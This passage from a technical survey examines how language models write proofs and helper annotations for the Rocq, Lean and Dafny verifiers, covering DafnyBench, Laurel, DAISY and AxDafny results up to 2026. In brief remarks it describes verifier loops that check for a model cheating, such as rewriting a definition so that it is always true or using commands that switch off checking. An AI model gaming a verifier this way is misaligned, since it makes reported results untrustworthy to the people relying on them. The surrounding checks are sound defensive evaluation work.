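Either names or whole sequences of steps could be repeating. To separate the two, Hellendoorn and colleagues tried a cache that remembers single tokens but no sequences. On HOL Light it lowered the figure only to 2.41 bits, compared with 1.28 for the full cache, so the order of the steps repeats there as well as the vocabulary. They gave no such figure for Rocq, where names may matter much more. The longest tokens in Rocq files are mostly names of other theorems, and the cache captures their reuse. In *Deep Generation of Coq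 Lemma Names Using Elaborated Terms*, Nie, Palmskog and colleagues (2020) often found parts of lemma names that occur in only one file, such as the `mg` in `mg_eq_proof`. A model can't learn such a fragment from other files, so they built one that could copy from the lemma's statement.

Two features of the study make proofs look more predictable than they would be in practice. The split was random across 17 projects, so the model had usually seen other files from the same project as the test file. The files also contain definitions and theorem statements as well as proofs, so the figures describe everything people write in Rocq, not just the routine steps.

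### Machine-written proofs against Mathlib

A model trained on human proofs now encounters a lot of text that no human wrote. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares Mathlib with OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics, which has 524 projects and 26 million lines of Lean. Aryal trained an n-gram model on Mathlib's source code to predict each token from the previous four. The model predicted OpenAI's library less well, with a cross-entropy of 7.00 bits per token, compared with 5.15 on parts of Mathlib it had not seen.

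These numbers are not comparable with the 2018 ones because Aryal split each name into pieces, so that `le_succ_of_le` became `le`, `succ`, `of` and `le`. The model also had to spell out any unknown piece letter by letter, which takes many predictions.

Names of lemmas, hypotheses and definitions account for 76% of the gap between the two libraries. Subject matter does not explain the gap, since OpenAI's projects took more bits to predict in all 17 areas of mathematics that both libraries cover well. Most of the gap also has little to do with whether a machine wrote the proofs. Human research projects in Lean took 6.67 bits, much nearer to OpenAI's library than to Mathlib, while the parts of those projects that their authors meant to add to Mathlib took 5.15, the same as Mathlib. Mathlib's reviewers enforce a house style, which is most of what the model had learned.

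Aryal compiled 96 randomly chosen OpenAI projects and examined their proof terms, the complete derivations that Lean builds from the tactics and passes to its checker. Aryal erased the names in these terms and kept only the kind of each step, such as "join two equations into a third". A model trained on Mathlib's steps in this form predicted OpenAI's proofs and Mathlib's equally well, at 3.27 bits per step for both.

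The tie is slightly misleading because OpenAI's proofs state many superfluous intermediate claims, which are easy to predict and lower the average. On proofs without this padding, the figures are 3.37 bits for OpenAI and 3.13 for Mathlib, a small gap compared with the one in the text. The mix of steps differs more. The difference between OpenAI's mix and Mathlib's is 5.8 times the difference between random samples of Mathlib and the rest of the library. After Aryal collapsed the output of automatic tactics into single steps, it was still more than three times that baseline. The same treatment reduced the difference between human research code and Mathlib to 1.1 times the baseline, though that figure is based on only 11 projects from two efforts.

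### Claims that save nothing

The padding needs a closer look, because intermediate claims are the Lean counterpart of Dafny's helper assertions. Aryal's example is a proof that a ≤ c + 1, given that a ≤ b and b ≤ c. The proof first records a ≤ c under the name `h3` and then uses `h3` once. Without the name, the proof of a ≤ c could stand directly where the second step needs it, and the whole would be a little shorter. Naming a claim saves space only if the proof uses it repeatedly. If the claim's own proof has s steps and the rest uses it u times, naming it pays when

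(u − 1) × s > u + 1

Naming a claim that is used only once never shortens the proof, because the left side is 0. If a claim has a ten-step proof and is used twice, the left side is 10 and the right side is 3, so naming it shortens the proof.

Among proofs with at least ten steps, 40% of OpenAI's are longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's and 26% of those in the human research projects. Almost all of the extra length comes from claims that a proof uses exactly once. Aryal describes these as claims that do no work, which is a fair description of the finished derivation, but they may still have helped in writing it. A typical one is an equation that the author states and proves with a single call to an arithmetic tactic, and the purpose of helper assertions is to cut a proof into pieces small enough for automation. In Mathlib, too, 74% of intermediate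 claims are used only once.

OpenAI's proofs also leave out intermediate claims that would make them shorter. To measure this, Aryal expanded each proof until no intermediate claims were left, looked for pieces that occur more than once, and calculated how much shorter the proof would be with a name for each repeated piece worth naming. The "realized" share is the fraction of this possible reduction, measured in bits, that the author's own claims achieve. For example, suppose an expanded proof has 100 steps, the author's claims reduce it to 80, and the calculated layout reduces it to 64. The author's claims achieve log₂(100/80) = 0.32 bits out of a possible log₂(100/64) = 0.64, so the share is 50%.

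Mathlib achieves 73% of the possible saving, the human research projects 61%, and OpenAI's library 31%. Part of this difference comes from automatic tactics, which write long, repetitive certificates into a proof term. An author can't name a piece inside a certificate. On proofs that call no such tactics, the shares rise to 86%, 82% and 55%.

Naming every repeated piece worth naming would shorten OpenAI's proofs by about 8% on average and Mathlib's by about 3%. The method counts a piece as repeated only if it recurs exactly. Most routine steps recur with the same form but a different array or inequality, and the method doesn't detect a general lemma that covers many such cases. So these percentages measure how tidily proofs handle exact repetition, not how much of a proof is routine.

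For a model trained on human proofs, the kinds of steps seem to carry over to new projects much better than the names do. Even human research code would be about 1.5 bits per token harder to predict for a model that knows only Mathlib. Like the cache result, this suggests that a model needs access to the file and project it is working on, which a transformer has if they are in its prompt. Training on AI-written proofs would teach a model to state unnecessary claims, which makes proofs longer but not incorrect. Aryal did not train a prover, so both points are inferences from the measurements.

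### Patterns with names

People deal with repetition by naming what repeats. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression is all you need* that human mathematics differs from the vast number of other valid deductions because nested definitions, lemmas and theorems compress it. If so, a good library will look less repetitive than the reasoning behind it, because its contributors have already turned the repeated steps into lemmas.

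*Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving* (Xin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes TacMiner, a program that turns repeated proof patterns into named tactics. It converts each Rocq proof into a graph that records which tactics use the results of which others. The graph ignores the order in which the author wrote independent steps, so two proofs that look different on the page can share a pattern. TacMiner then searches for the common pattern that would shorten the whole collection most, makes it a new tactic, rewrites the proofs with it, and repeats the process.

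Two of the tactics in the worked example are routine. One unfolds a definition inside a hypothesis and uses that hypothesis to rewrite the goal. The other splits on the possible forms of a value, unfolds a definition in the first case, and finishes the second with Rocq's `auto` command.

The test collection was 918 proofs in 14 topics, from a textbook, a library for large numbers, work on program logics, and CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq. TacMiner learned patterns from 65% of the proofs in each topic, and these patterns shortened the rest by 26% overall. An older method that compares the text of proofs line by line shortened them by 9%. In the topic where TacMiner worked best, the proofs became 37% shorter.

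When TacMiner mined every topic in full, it found about 900 patterns, used 2,430 times in total, or fewer than three times each on average. The average pattern combines between three and four tactics. So proof steps do repeat, but most of the repetition comes from many small, rarely used patterns that each belong to one topic.

Xin and colleagues also gave the new tactics to Copra, a proving tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Copra proved 11 of 50 theorems with the built-in tactics and 30 with the new ones. They chose theorems that Copra could partly prove on its own and whose known proofs use at least one new tactic. The result therefore reflects how well a model can use new tactics where they are known to apply, and the gain would be smaller on ordinary theorems.

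Similar repetition appears in hardware verification. *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions* (2026) sorts the helper assertions that an AI agent wrote for proofs about circuit designs into eight categories, plus "Other". One category contains assertions that no two live entries share an identifier, and another contains assertions that a queue's pointers agree with its element count. This is weaker evidence than TacMiner's because almost any set of assertions would fit into eight broad categories and "Other".

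### Eight hints for Dafny

A more direct test is to write down a few patterns and see how many programs they help a model verify. Banerjee and colleagues did this in January 2026 with DafnyPro, the source of the array-slice example. An expert wrote eight hints that weren't specific to any program. When a model's attempt fails, DafnyPro shows it the hints and all its failed attempts, and the model picks out what seems relevant for the next try.

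Half of the hints are about collections:

- After a loop over an array, assert that the slice up to the array's length is the whole array.
- Do the same when the loop builds up a sequence that the method returns as an array.
- If the specification applies a recursive function such as a sum, add `assert arr[..i+1] == arr[..i] + [arr[i]];` inside the loop, so that the function's definition lines up with one pass.
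- If the program counts the elements of a set that meet some condition, assert whether each new element enlarges that set.

Three others concern loop invariants. One is to check that the invariant holds before the first pass, where off-by-one errors are common. Another is to add an exception for boundary cases. If a counter starts at 1, the invariant `1 <= i <= n` is false on entry when n is 0, but `n == 0 || 1 <= i <= n` is true. The third is to replace a complicated set of conditions on part of an array with one stronger condition on all of it, which is often easier to prove.

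The last hint is for recursive methods that handle a negative number by flipping its sign. Going from −5 to 5 doesn't change the absolute value, so the absolute value alone can't prove that the recursion ends. The hint therefore gives Dafny a pair of quantities, first whether the number is negative and then its absolute value. Flipping the sign lowers the first, and later calls lower the second.

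Banerjee and colleagues measured how much the hints improved the results of two Claude models. DafnyBench is a collection of 782 programs from the internet, and HumanEval-Dafny is a Dafny version of a standard set of coding exercises. In DafnyPro, "pruning" means automatically removing invariants that the verifier can't confirm.

| Benchmark | Model | Gain from hints | Gain from pruning | Final success rate |
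|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.0 points | 3.2 points | 86.2% |
| DafnyBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.9 points | 3.1 points | 85.7% |
| HumanEval-Dafny | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6 points | 12.3 points | 95.3% |
| HumanEval-Dafny | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.1 points | 5.7 points | 94.4% |

Eight short hints let each model solve roughly 80 more DafnyBench programs. This large gain is the best evidence so far that a few recurring steps block many proofs. The newer model gained no less than the older one, which suggests it had not already learned these tricks in training.

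The 34 points on HumanEval-Dafny are harder to trust. The gains from hints and pruning for Claude 3.5 Sonnet add up to 46 points on this benchmark, but Banerjee and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the whole system beat its baseline by 14 to 16. On DafnyBench, the gains add up to close to the stated total.

They also don't say which programs the expert studied before writing the hints. If these included failures from the benchmarks, the hints would fit the benchmarks better than new code. A fair repeat of the experiment would write the hints from one set of programs and test them on another.

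The list can also come from a model rather than an expert. When Banerjee and colleagues gave a model one failed attempt and the correct solution, it wrote the array-slice hint. *VeriSkill* (2026) turns feedback from verifiers into a written skill that other models can use with other verifiers. The workflow in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* keeps files of lessons from earlier proofs, and a technique from a graph algorithm later helped with proofs in a quite different subject, transition systems.

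### From tokens to whole steps

A model's score for predicting single tokens is a poor guide to whether it can write a complete step. If it gets each token right 70% of the time and errors are independent, it gets a 20-token step exactly right with probability 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%.

Errors are not independent, though. Once a model has written `assert a[..] ==`, the rest of the array-slice assertion is nearly determined. The hard part is deciding to write an assertion there, and an average over every token in a file, including brackets and semicolons, barely measures that decision. A model can score well and still fail at the one token that matters, or score poorly because of variable names that don't affect the proof.

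A proof step also doesn't have to match the original exactly. Dafny accepts the assertion with its sides swapped too, as `assert a[..a.Length] == a[..];`, and Banerjee and colleagues print both versions. A score based on matching the original text would count one of them as wrong.

The checker also catches wrong guesses, so they do little harm. In *Generating Correctness Proofs with Neural Networks*, Sanchez-Stern, Alhessi and colleagues (2019) trained small neural networks, of an older kind than today's transformers, on proofs from CompCert. The networks predicted the tactic used in the human proof 32% of the time and, when they did, chose the same argument 89% of the time. The whole command matched a little over 28% of the time. At that rate, five commands in a row would match about 0.2% of the time.

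Their system nevertheless proved 97 of 501 test theorems, or 19%. At each step it ran several of the commands it rated most likely in Rocq, dropped those that made no progress, and continued from the rest. Many of the 97 proofs were probably short, but the search could succeed with any valid proof, not just the human one.

The same effect appears when single-step accuracy is high. In *GamePad* (2018), a model that chose the right step 95% of the time on simple algebra completed only 14 of 50 proofs when a single failed step ended the attempt. A second approach completed all 50, averaging one failed step per proof.

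## Tests that delete helper annotations and ask a model to restore them

Most researchers who test how well general-purpose models write missing annotations use the same design. They take code that a verifier already accepts, delete some or all of the annotations, give the remainder to a model, and run the verifier on the answer. The original code verified, so a solution exists. Since the verifier checks the answer, the model doesn't have to write the same lines that a person wrote.

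The results depend heavily on how much the researchers delete. Removing one assertion from a finished proof leaves a small gap, but removing a program's assertions and loop invariants may leave little of its proof.

### One assertion at a time

Mugnier, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Laurel*, tested the smallest gap. They used three Dafny codebases that Amazon engineers maintain: Dafny's standard library, a formal model of Cedar (a language for rules about who may access what), and a library of verified random-number algorithms. The codebases total about 33,000 lines, with 2,613 assertions but only 108 loop invariants, because most of the code is lemmas, which rarely contain loops. The test therefore covers helper assertions almost entirely.

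Mugnier and colleagues deleted each assertion individually and reran Dafny. If the proof still succeeded, they left that assertion out of the test. They found many such assertions, and suspect that people try several while debugging and forget to remove the ones that did nothing. The remaining tasks (145, judging by the published percentages) form a collection called DafnyGym. Half of them come from lemmas longer than 18 lines.

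One task comes from Cedar's code for reading decimal numbers. The function `ParseDecStr` splits a string such as "123.456" into the digits before the point, "123", and the rest, ".456". The lemma below, simplified and with variables renamed, states that this works for any digits followed by a point and more text.

```
lemma DigitsThenPoint(ds: string, rest: string)
  requires forall i | 0 <= i < |ds| :: '0' <= ds[i] <= '9'
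  ensures ParseDecStr(ds + "." + rest).value.0 == ds
  ensures ParseDecStr(ds + "." + rest).value.1 == "." + rest
{
  if |ds| == 0 {
  } else {
    DigitsThenPoint(ds[1..], rest);
    // the deleted assertion stood here
  }
}
```

The proof is an induction on the number of digits. The lemma calls itself on the digits after the first one, which establishes the claim for the shorter string, and there Dafny gets stuck. The deleted line was

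```
assert ds + "." + rest == [ds[0]] + (ds[1..] + "." + rest);
```

If `ds` is "12" and `rest` is "5", this means that "12.5" is "1" followed by "2.5", which is another case of extensional equality. The solver has a fact about "2.5" but hasn't connected that string to "12.5".

Mugnier and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the lemma and Dafny's error message. It suggested asserting that every character of `ds` is a digit, which is already a precondition; that the first character is a digit; and that `rest` is not empty, which may be false. All three assertions were also in the wrong place.

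### A placeholder and some examples

Laurel, the tool that Mugnier and colleagues built, improves the prompt in two ways. First, it tells the model where the assertion should go. Dafny's error message identifies the postcondition that failed and the branch where it failed, here the `else` part. Laurel inserts a placeholder inside that branch, as close before the failure as it can. The missing line wouldn't make sense outside the branch, because `ds` could be empty there and have no first character.

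The second is to show the model six assertions from the same codebase, taken from lemmas that resemble the broken one. To compare two lines of code, Laurel splits them into tokens, treats all names as equal, and matches as many tokens as it can in order. The score is the number of matched tokens divided by the number of tokens in the longer line. For example, `F(s[1..]);` has nine tokens, and all nine match in order within the eleven tokens of `G(t[1..], u);`, so the score is 9/11, or 0.82. To compare two lemmas, Laurel matches their lines in order, adds up the scores of the matched pairs, and divides by the number of lines in the longer lemma.

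Since names don't count, this finds lemmas with the same shape, whatever they are about. For the decimal lemma it found this assertion elsewhere in Cedar:

```
assert wrapNumSegs(s)+[DC] == wrapNumSegs([s[0]]) + (wrapNumSegs(s[1..])+[DC]);
```

It also takes off the first element and regroups what is left. With this example and the placeholder, GPT-4o wrote the correct line.

The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o solved within ten attempts.

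| What GPT-4o received | Solved |
|---|---|
| The lemma only | 6.2% |
| The lemma and the first error message | about 15% |
| The lemma, plus a new error message after each failure | 29.6% |
| The lemma with a placeholder | 34.4% |
| Placeholder and error message | 26.2% |
| Similar examples, no placeholder | 46.8% |
| Placeholder and random examples | 51.7% |
| Placeholder and similar examples | 56.6% |

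Marking where the missing assertion belonged with a placeholder raised the success rate more than fivefold, so finding the location was much of the difficulty. Adding the error message to the placeholder lowered the rate. Mugnier and colleagues think the message led the model to repeat the failed claim as its assertion.

Six random assertions from the same codebase added another 17 points. Choosing similar ones added five more points, or seven tasks. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain that difference. Most of the benefit seems to come from seeing any of the project's own assertions. This fits Hellendoorn and colleagues' finding that much of the repetition in proofs is local to a file or project. The effect was largest in Cedar, whose lemmas use many of its own types and functions. There the model solved 16.6% of the tasks with the placeholder alone, and every set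 of examples added at least 30 points.

The examples could be any assertion in the codebase except the deleted one, including others from the same lemma, so the model sometimes saw something very close to the answer. This is realistic for repairing one broken line in a mature project, but it gives the model more help than it would have in a new project. The success rate rose gradually on a sample of 13 tasks as Mugnier and colleagues made more of the existing assertions available.

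Some failures came from a lack of context. One missing assertion used the function `inferArith2`, which appeared nowhere else in the lemma. The model guessed `inferArith` from the examples and was one character off. Another lemma mentioned the function `Flatten` nine times, and the model kept putting it into its answers, but the missing line was only `assert xs + ys == ys;`, in a branch where `xs` is empty.

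The main test used only GPT-4o, so the 56.6% result is for a 2024 model. Mugnier and colleagues expected that better models might need less of this help.

### Why two missing assertions are harder than one

*DAISY* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2025) extended the method to ordinary programs as well as lemmas, and to several missing assertions. The figures below come from a revised version of the paper, which uses models chosen in January 2026. Its tasks come from DafnyBench, the collection of 782 programs on which Banerjee and colleagues tested their hints. Of these tasks, 236 have one necessary assertion deleted, 184 have two deleted, and 28 have all of them deleted (at least three).

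DAISY looks for the gaps in two ways. It applies rules like Laurel's to the error message, but its rules cover more kinds of error, such as a loop invariant that Dafny can't prove. It also gives a model the error message and the program with numbered lines, and asks where assertions are missing. A model then proposes up to ten assertions for each position found by either method, and Dafny tests them.

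One of their examples, slightly simplified, searches a sorted sequence for the block of elements equal to 10.

```
var q := [1, 2, 2, 5, 10, 10, 10, 23];
var i, j := FindRange(q, 10);
assert i == 4 && j == 7;
```

A person can count along the list and see that the block starts at position 4 and ends just before position 7, but Dafny can't prove the last line. The postconditions of `FindRange` guarantee that every element before `i` is smaller than 10, every element from `i` up to `j` equals 10, and every element from `j` on is larger. The solver applies these general statements only to positions that appear in its formulas, as with the triggers for sequence equality. The deleted assertions, which stated that elements 4, 5 and 6 equal 10 and that element 7 is larger, put those positions in the formulas.

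DAISY found a different pair of assertions. The first is that 10 occurs somewhere between `i` and `j`, and the second is that `j` is either the end of the sequence or the position of an element larger than 10. Dafny accepted these, and the proof fails without either of them.

The table shows results for two models Anthropic released in 2025, the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. In the last row, Silva and colleagues told the model where the deleted assertions had been.

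| Model | One missing | Two missing | All missing | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.4% | 14.1% | 21.4% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.0% | 35.9% | 21.4% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, positions given | 91.1% | 65.2% | 50.0% | 77.9% |

The "all missing" column has only 28 tasks, too few to compare the models, and a score of 21.4% is six tasks. The drop from one missing assertion to two is much better established. Opus solved about 86% of the tasks with one missing assertion and 36% of those with two. If finding the second assertion were independent of finding the first, it would have solved about 74% (0.86²) of the two-assertion tasks.

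Much of this comes from having to find where the assertions go. The rules rely on an error message, which points to only one place. Opus solved 6% of the two-assertion tasks with positions from the rules alone, 33% with positions chosen by a model, and 65% with the original positions. Even 65% is below the 83% expected if its 91% success rate on single assertions applied independently to each of the two.

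Silva and colleagues also chose pairs in which the proof needs both assertions, so restoring only one still leaves an error, and the model usually gets no sign that half of its answer is right. Ten candidates at each of two positions make 100 pairs, but DAISY tests only the ten pairs whose members have the same rank, besides testing each candidate alone. If one correct assertion is first on its list and the other is third, DAISY never tries them together.

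The comparison with 74% is a little unfair, however, because the two sets contain different mixes of programs. A method with two necessary assertions gives two single-assertion tasks and one pair, while a method with six gives six single-assertion tasks and 15 pairs. Methods that need many assertions therefore account for a larger share of the pairs, and tasks from those methods are probably harder.

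Random examples helped Laurel a great deal but barely helped here. When given the positions of the missing annotations, Haiku solved 40.6% of all tasks without examples, 41.1% with random examples, and up to 50% with relevant ones. Random examples probably helped so little because DafnyBench consists mostly of unrelated programs, so a random example usually comes from a different project.

Many of the single assertions that no method could restore were about splitting a sequence in two, such as `assert r == r[..k] + r[k..];`. A human reader would accept this immediately, and it is close to one of the eight hints that Banerjee and colleagues wrote. The models often tried something more complicated with multisets instead. Silva and colleagues suggest adding templates for these sequence equalities to the prompt.

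### DafnyBench from 2024 to 2026

*DafnyBench* itself (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) sets a larger task. It removes every assertion and loop invariant from 782 verified programs, 556 from GitHub and 226 from two earlier collections, and does not mark where they were. A model has ten attempts to make each program verify and sees Dafny's error message after each failure. It must keep the preconditions and postconditions and cannot use two commands that switch off checking.

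In the baseline without a model, Dafny verified 26.9% of the stripped programs, or about 210, so their proofs didn't need the deleted annotations. Some of these annotations are probably leftovers like the ones in the Amazon code. Others, as Silva and colleagues point out, are small tests. Deleting `assert i == 4 && j == 7;` from the program above, for example, leaves Dafny with nothing difficult to prove.

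The best model in 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, verified 67.8% of the programs, ahead of two versions of GPT-4 at about 60%. The best models verified about 54% on the first attempt, and their success rate levelled off after about five attempts. Success rates were lower for longer programs and for those with more deleted text.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) retested models on all 782 programs in September 2025, using the original prompts. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89.2%. The abstract reports a rise from 68% to 96% in about a year, but the 96% counts a program as solved if any of the tested models solved it. The comparable rise for a single model is from 68% to 89%.

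The newest results are from October 2026. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on part of DafnyBench after deleting all proof annotations, including termination arguments and lemma calls. Each model could consult the verifier over up to 20 turns. Opus verified 95.4% and Sonnet 90.7%.

When the same models had to write the program as well as its annotations, they scored slightly higher, at 97.6% and 92.7%. The two tests used somewhat different sets of programs, so the differences may mean little. But writing both could plausibly be easier, because a model can then choose code that is easy to verify instead of having to annotate someone else's.

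### The repair loop in AxDafny

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, June 2026) studied how much repeated repair adds. One model receives the stripped file and returns a fully annotated version. A program then checks that the original preconditions and postconditions remain and that the file doesn't use any known way to bypass the verifier. If the file passes, Dafny runs and reports which claims it couldn't prove and where, sometimes with a counterexample. Finally, a second model looks for cheating that the fixed checks would miss, such as rewriting a definition so that it is always true.

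AxDafny sends any failure back to the proposer, along with the proposer's previous attempt and reasoning. It keeps older attempts only as notes. After each round, a separate model call rewrites these notes to include the latest lesson, so the proposer can avoid repeating mistakes without rereading every file. AxDafny allows up to 20 rounds.

With the loop, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro verified 725 of the 782 programs (92.7%), compared with 68.5% in a single attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from 54.6% in one attempt to 88.9% with the loop, and to 92.0% when it could also add its own helper lemmas. Breen and colleagues compare their 92.7% with the 86.2% reported by Banerjee and colleagues, which they describe as the best earlier result. They leave out the 89.2% that Bursuc and colleagues had reported nine months earlier, which would reduce their lead from 6.5 points to 3.5.

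GPT-5.5 succeeded on about 54% of programs in a single attempt, no better than the best models did on their first attempt in 2024. But models have become much better at recovering from failure. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus later solved about 30% of the programs it had failed at first, assuming a first-attempt success rate of 54%. In AxDafny, GPT-5.5 and Gemini each later solved about three quarters of the programs they had failed at first. AxDafny allowed more attempts, but most of the gains in both studies came in the first five, so the extra attempts explain little of the difference. The notes and fuller feedback may explain some of it.

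Most gains come in the early rounds, partly because the programs that are easiest for the model tend to verify first. Suppose that of every 100 programs, 60 have a 90% chance of verifying in each round, 30 have a 40% chance, and 10 have a 2% chance. On average, 66 verify in the first round, 89 by the fifth and 93 by the fifteenth. The example is invented, but its totals resemble Gemini's results, which were 68.5% in one attempt, more than 85.3% by the fifth round and 92.7% at the end.

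In this invented example the model learns nothing from its errors, so its chances never improve, yet the curve still flattens after five rounds. The shape of the curve therefore can't show how much the error messages and notes help. To measure that, Breen and colleagues would have needed to give the model the same number of fresh attempts without feedback, but they compared the loop only with a single attempt.

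Extra rounds kept improving results for longer when the model also had to write the program, which is harder than annotating one that someone has already verified. Breen and colleagues translated 250 competition problems into Dafny specifications. GPT-5.5 solved 56.4% of them over repeated rounds, against 11.6% in a single attempt. With repeated rounds, it solved 28% of the hardest 50.

### Leaving out the programs that need no help

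The DafnyBench scores still include the 210 or so programs that need no help. If the no-help baseline is *b*, the success rate is *s*, and the model spoils none of the programs that needed no help, its success rate on the others is

(s − b) / (1 − b)

For Gemini in AxDafny, the corrected success rate is (92.7 − 26.9) / (100 − 26.9), or 90%. Of the 782 programs, 572 needed helper annotations, and the model supplied them for 515. The same correction lowers Claude 3 Opus's rate from 67.8% to 56%. The last column of this table shows the corrected rates, and every result covers all 782 programs.

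| Model | Date | Verified | Of programs that needed help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, up to ten attempts | June 2024 | 67.8% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, original prompts | September 2025 | 89.2% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5, one attempt | June 2026 | 54.6% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one attempt | June 2026 | 68.5% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5, AxDafny | June 2026 | 88.9% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, AxDafny | June 2026 | 92.7% | 90% |

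The correction assumes that the baseline and the model's result come from the same programs and the same version of Dafny, as they do for Claude 3 Opus. But Loughridge and colleagues measured the baseline with Dafny 4.3.0, and Banerjee and colleagues were already using 4.11.0 in their tests. A newer version might prove more or fewer programs without the helper annotations. This would barely change the highest scores. Gemini's corrected figure would be 91% with a baseline of 20% and 89% with a baseline of 35%. Lower scores would change more. With a baseline of 35%, GPT-5.5's corrected figure for a single attempt would fall from 38% to 30%.

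The assumption that a model never breaks a program that needed no help is less safe, because Dafny rejects a program if the model adds a false assertion. If the assumption is wrong, though, the corrected figures are too low. Gemini failed on 57 programs in total, so it succeeded on at least 90% of the 572 that needed help.

The tests by Mugnier and colleagues and by Silva and colleagues kept only deletions that made the proof fail, so their scores need no correction for proofs that still pass without the deleted annotations. The uncorrected DafnyBench scores include such proofs, so the 86% success rate for restoring one missing assertion is a stricter measure than those scores.

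### Damaged files

Banerjee and colleagues found that 70 of the 782 stripped programs didn't compile because of the script that had deleted the annotations. The script sometimes removed only the first line of a multi-line invariant. In one program, this left `else s[j] == old(s[j])` between the start of a loop and its body. To fix such a file, a model had to either recognise the leftover text as the end of an invariant and restore the beginning, or delete the text even though the prompt said never to modify the given lines. The leftover text also revealed part of the answer.

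After Banerjee and colleagues repaired all 70 files, the success rates of their two Claude models rose by 3.6 and 4.0 points, or about 30 programs each. Older scores on the original files therefore understate the models' ability by a few points. The repair may also have raised the no-help baseline, since a file that doesn't compile can't verify without help. If all 70 had verified once repaired, the baseline would be about 36%, and the 86.2% success rate Banerjee and colleagues reached would mean solving 78% of the programs that needed help, not 81%.

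### Solutions in the training data

The programs from GitHub were public, with their annotations, before the end of 2023. Loughridge and colleagues list the repositories they used so that others can avoid training on them, but a company that trains on public code may well have included them. A model that has seen a program's original annotations might recall them instead of working them out.

The evidence is against recall as the main explanation. GPT-4o solved only 6.2% of Laurel's tasks when given only the lemma, though the code was public. The assertions that DAISY found often differ from the originals. On its first attempt, GPT-5.5 solved only about 38% of the DafnyBench programs that needed help, and a model that remembered the answers should do better than that. Still, none of these observations rules out that models benefit from having seen a program they can't recite.

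Ma and colleagues tested on programs that they had kept out of the training data for their own small models, but the Claude models may have been trained on those programs.

Testing models on new programs would better show whether they are recalling annotations from their training data. *Toward Automated Contamination free Dafny Benchmark Generation* (Wang, Scazzariello and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that builds Dafny programs from task descriptions on programming websites. It produced 76 programs with properties to verify from the first 200 problems on LeetCode. The result is preliminary and includes no model scores. The pipeline would also remove only part of the contamination. A model could not have seen the new Dafny annotations, but it might know the algorithms well, because solutions to LeetCode problems in ordinary programming languages are all over the internet.

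### Routine steps and ideas in one score

DafnyBench deletes loop invariants along with assertions, and 600 of its 782 programs contain loops. Some invariants are routine, but others state the main idea of the algorithm. The benchmark's own example of a successful answer is a binary search, which looks for `x` in a sorted array by repeatedly discarding half of what remains. It needs two invariants:

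```
invariant 0 <= low <= high + 1 <= a.Length
invariant x !in a[..low] && x !in a[high + 1..]
```

The first annotation requires the two markers to stay within the array. The second requires that `x` not be in any part already discarded, which is why the search works. A newcomer would want the second one explained. A program counts as verified only if the model supplies everything the proof needs, so the score doesn't show whether a model that failed missed an idea or a routine detail such as a slice equality.

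A success is easier to interpret, because the model must have supplied both kinds wherever the proof needed both. This makes DafnyBench harder than a test of routine steps alone, so a model that restores 90% of the proofs that need help can clearly write most of the routine steps in programs of this kind. The programs are small, averaging about two methods, and each fits in one file. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that discusses the 2025 re-run, notes that the benchmark doesn't fully test proofs that depend on a larger repository. Cedar's proofs do depend on one, and GPT-4o did worst on them until it saw examples from the project.

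All of these tests also use code that is known to be correct. A developer whose proof fails usually doesn't know whether an assertion is missing or the program has a bug, and a model that keeps proposing assertions for a buggy program will use up all its attempts.

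## Training small models to write proof annotations

Large commercial models learned Dafny from whatever Dafny code happened to be in their training data. Wang and colleagues suggested training smaller models specifically on the steps that proofs repeat. Some models have open weights, meaning that their developers publish the parameters, which are the numbers that training produced. Anyone can download such a model and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on examples of one task. Researchers have done this for Dafny and a similar language, F*, mostly with models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

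### Few programs to learn from

The main obstacle is a shortage of examples. In June 2026, Breen and colleagues reported that a GitHub search returned about 120,000 Dafny files and 400 million Python files, or more than 3,000 Python files for each Dafny file. Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025), in *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation*, counted 409 repositories with Dafny code and over 15 million with Python.

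Most of the Dafny files can't be used for training. To build DafnyBench, Loughridge and colleagues collected every public Dafny file on GitHub from before the end of 2023, about 15,000 files. Only about 5,000 remained after they removed near-duplicates, and 1,112 after they dropped files that didn't verify and some that another benchmark already covered. Half of those had no postconditions or no annotations to learn from, which left 556. If the same share of today's 120,000 files were usable, they would yield about 4,400 programs.

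People can write more programs, but slowly. In *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2024) report that two of them spent about 220 hours writing 50 verified programs, or more than four hours per program, even though they started from working Python solutions.

Public code is about as scarce in F*, a language in which people write programs and proofs together and an SMT solver does much of the proving. The Stack v2, a public collection of over 3 billion files for training code models, has 29,600 F* files and 80.6 million Python files.

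### A search that lets Dafny find the position

One program can supply several training examples. *dafny-annotator* (Poesia, Loughridge and Amin, 2024) takes a verified program, removes its last annotation, and trains the model to write that annotation given the rest of the program. It then removes the next-to-last annotation, and so on. A program with three annotations gives three examples, and in the last one the model sees no annotations.

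The trained model writes one annotation at a time and doesn't have to say where it goes. A post on the Dafny blog in 2025 illustrates the procedure with a method that finds the whole-number square root of a number. With its variables renamed, it looks like this:

```
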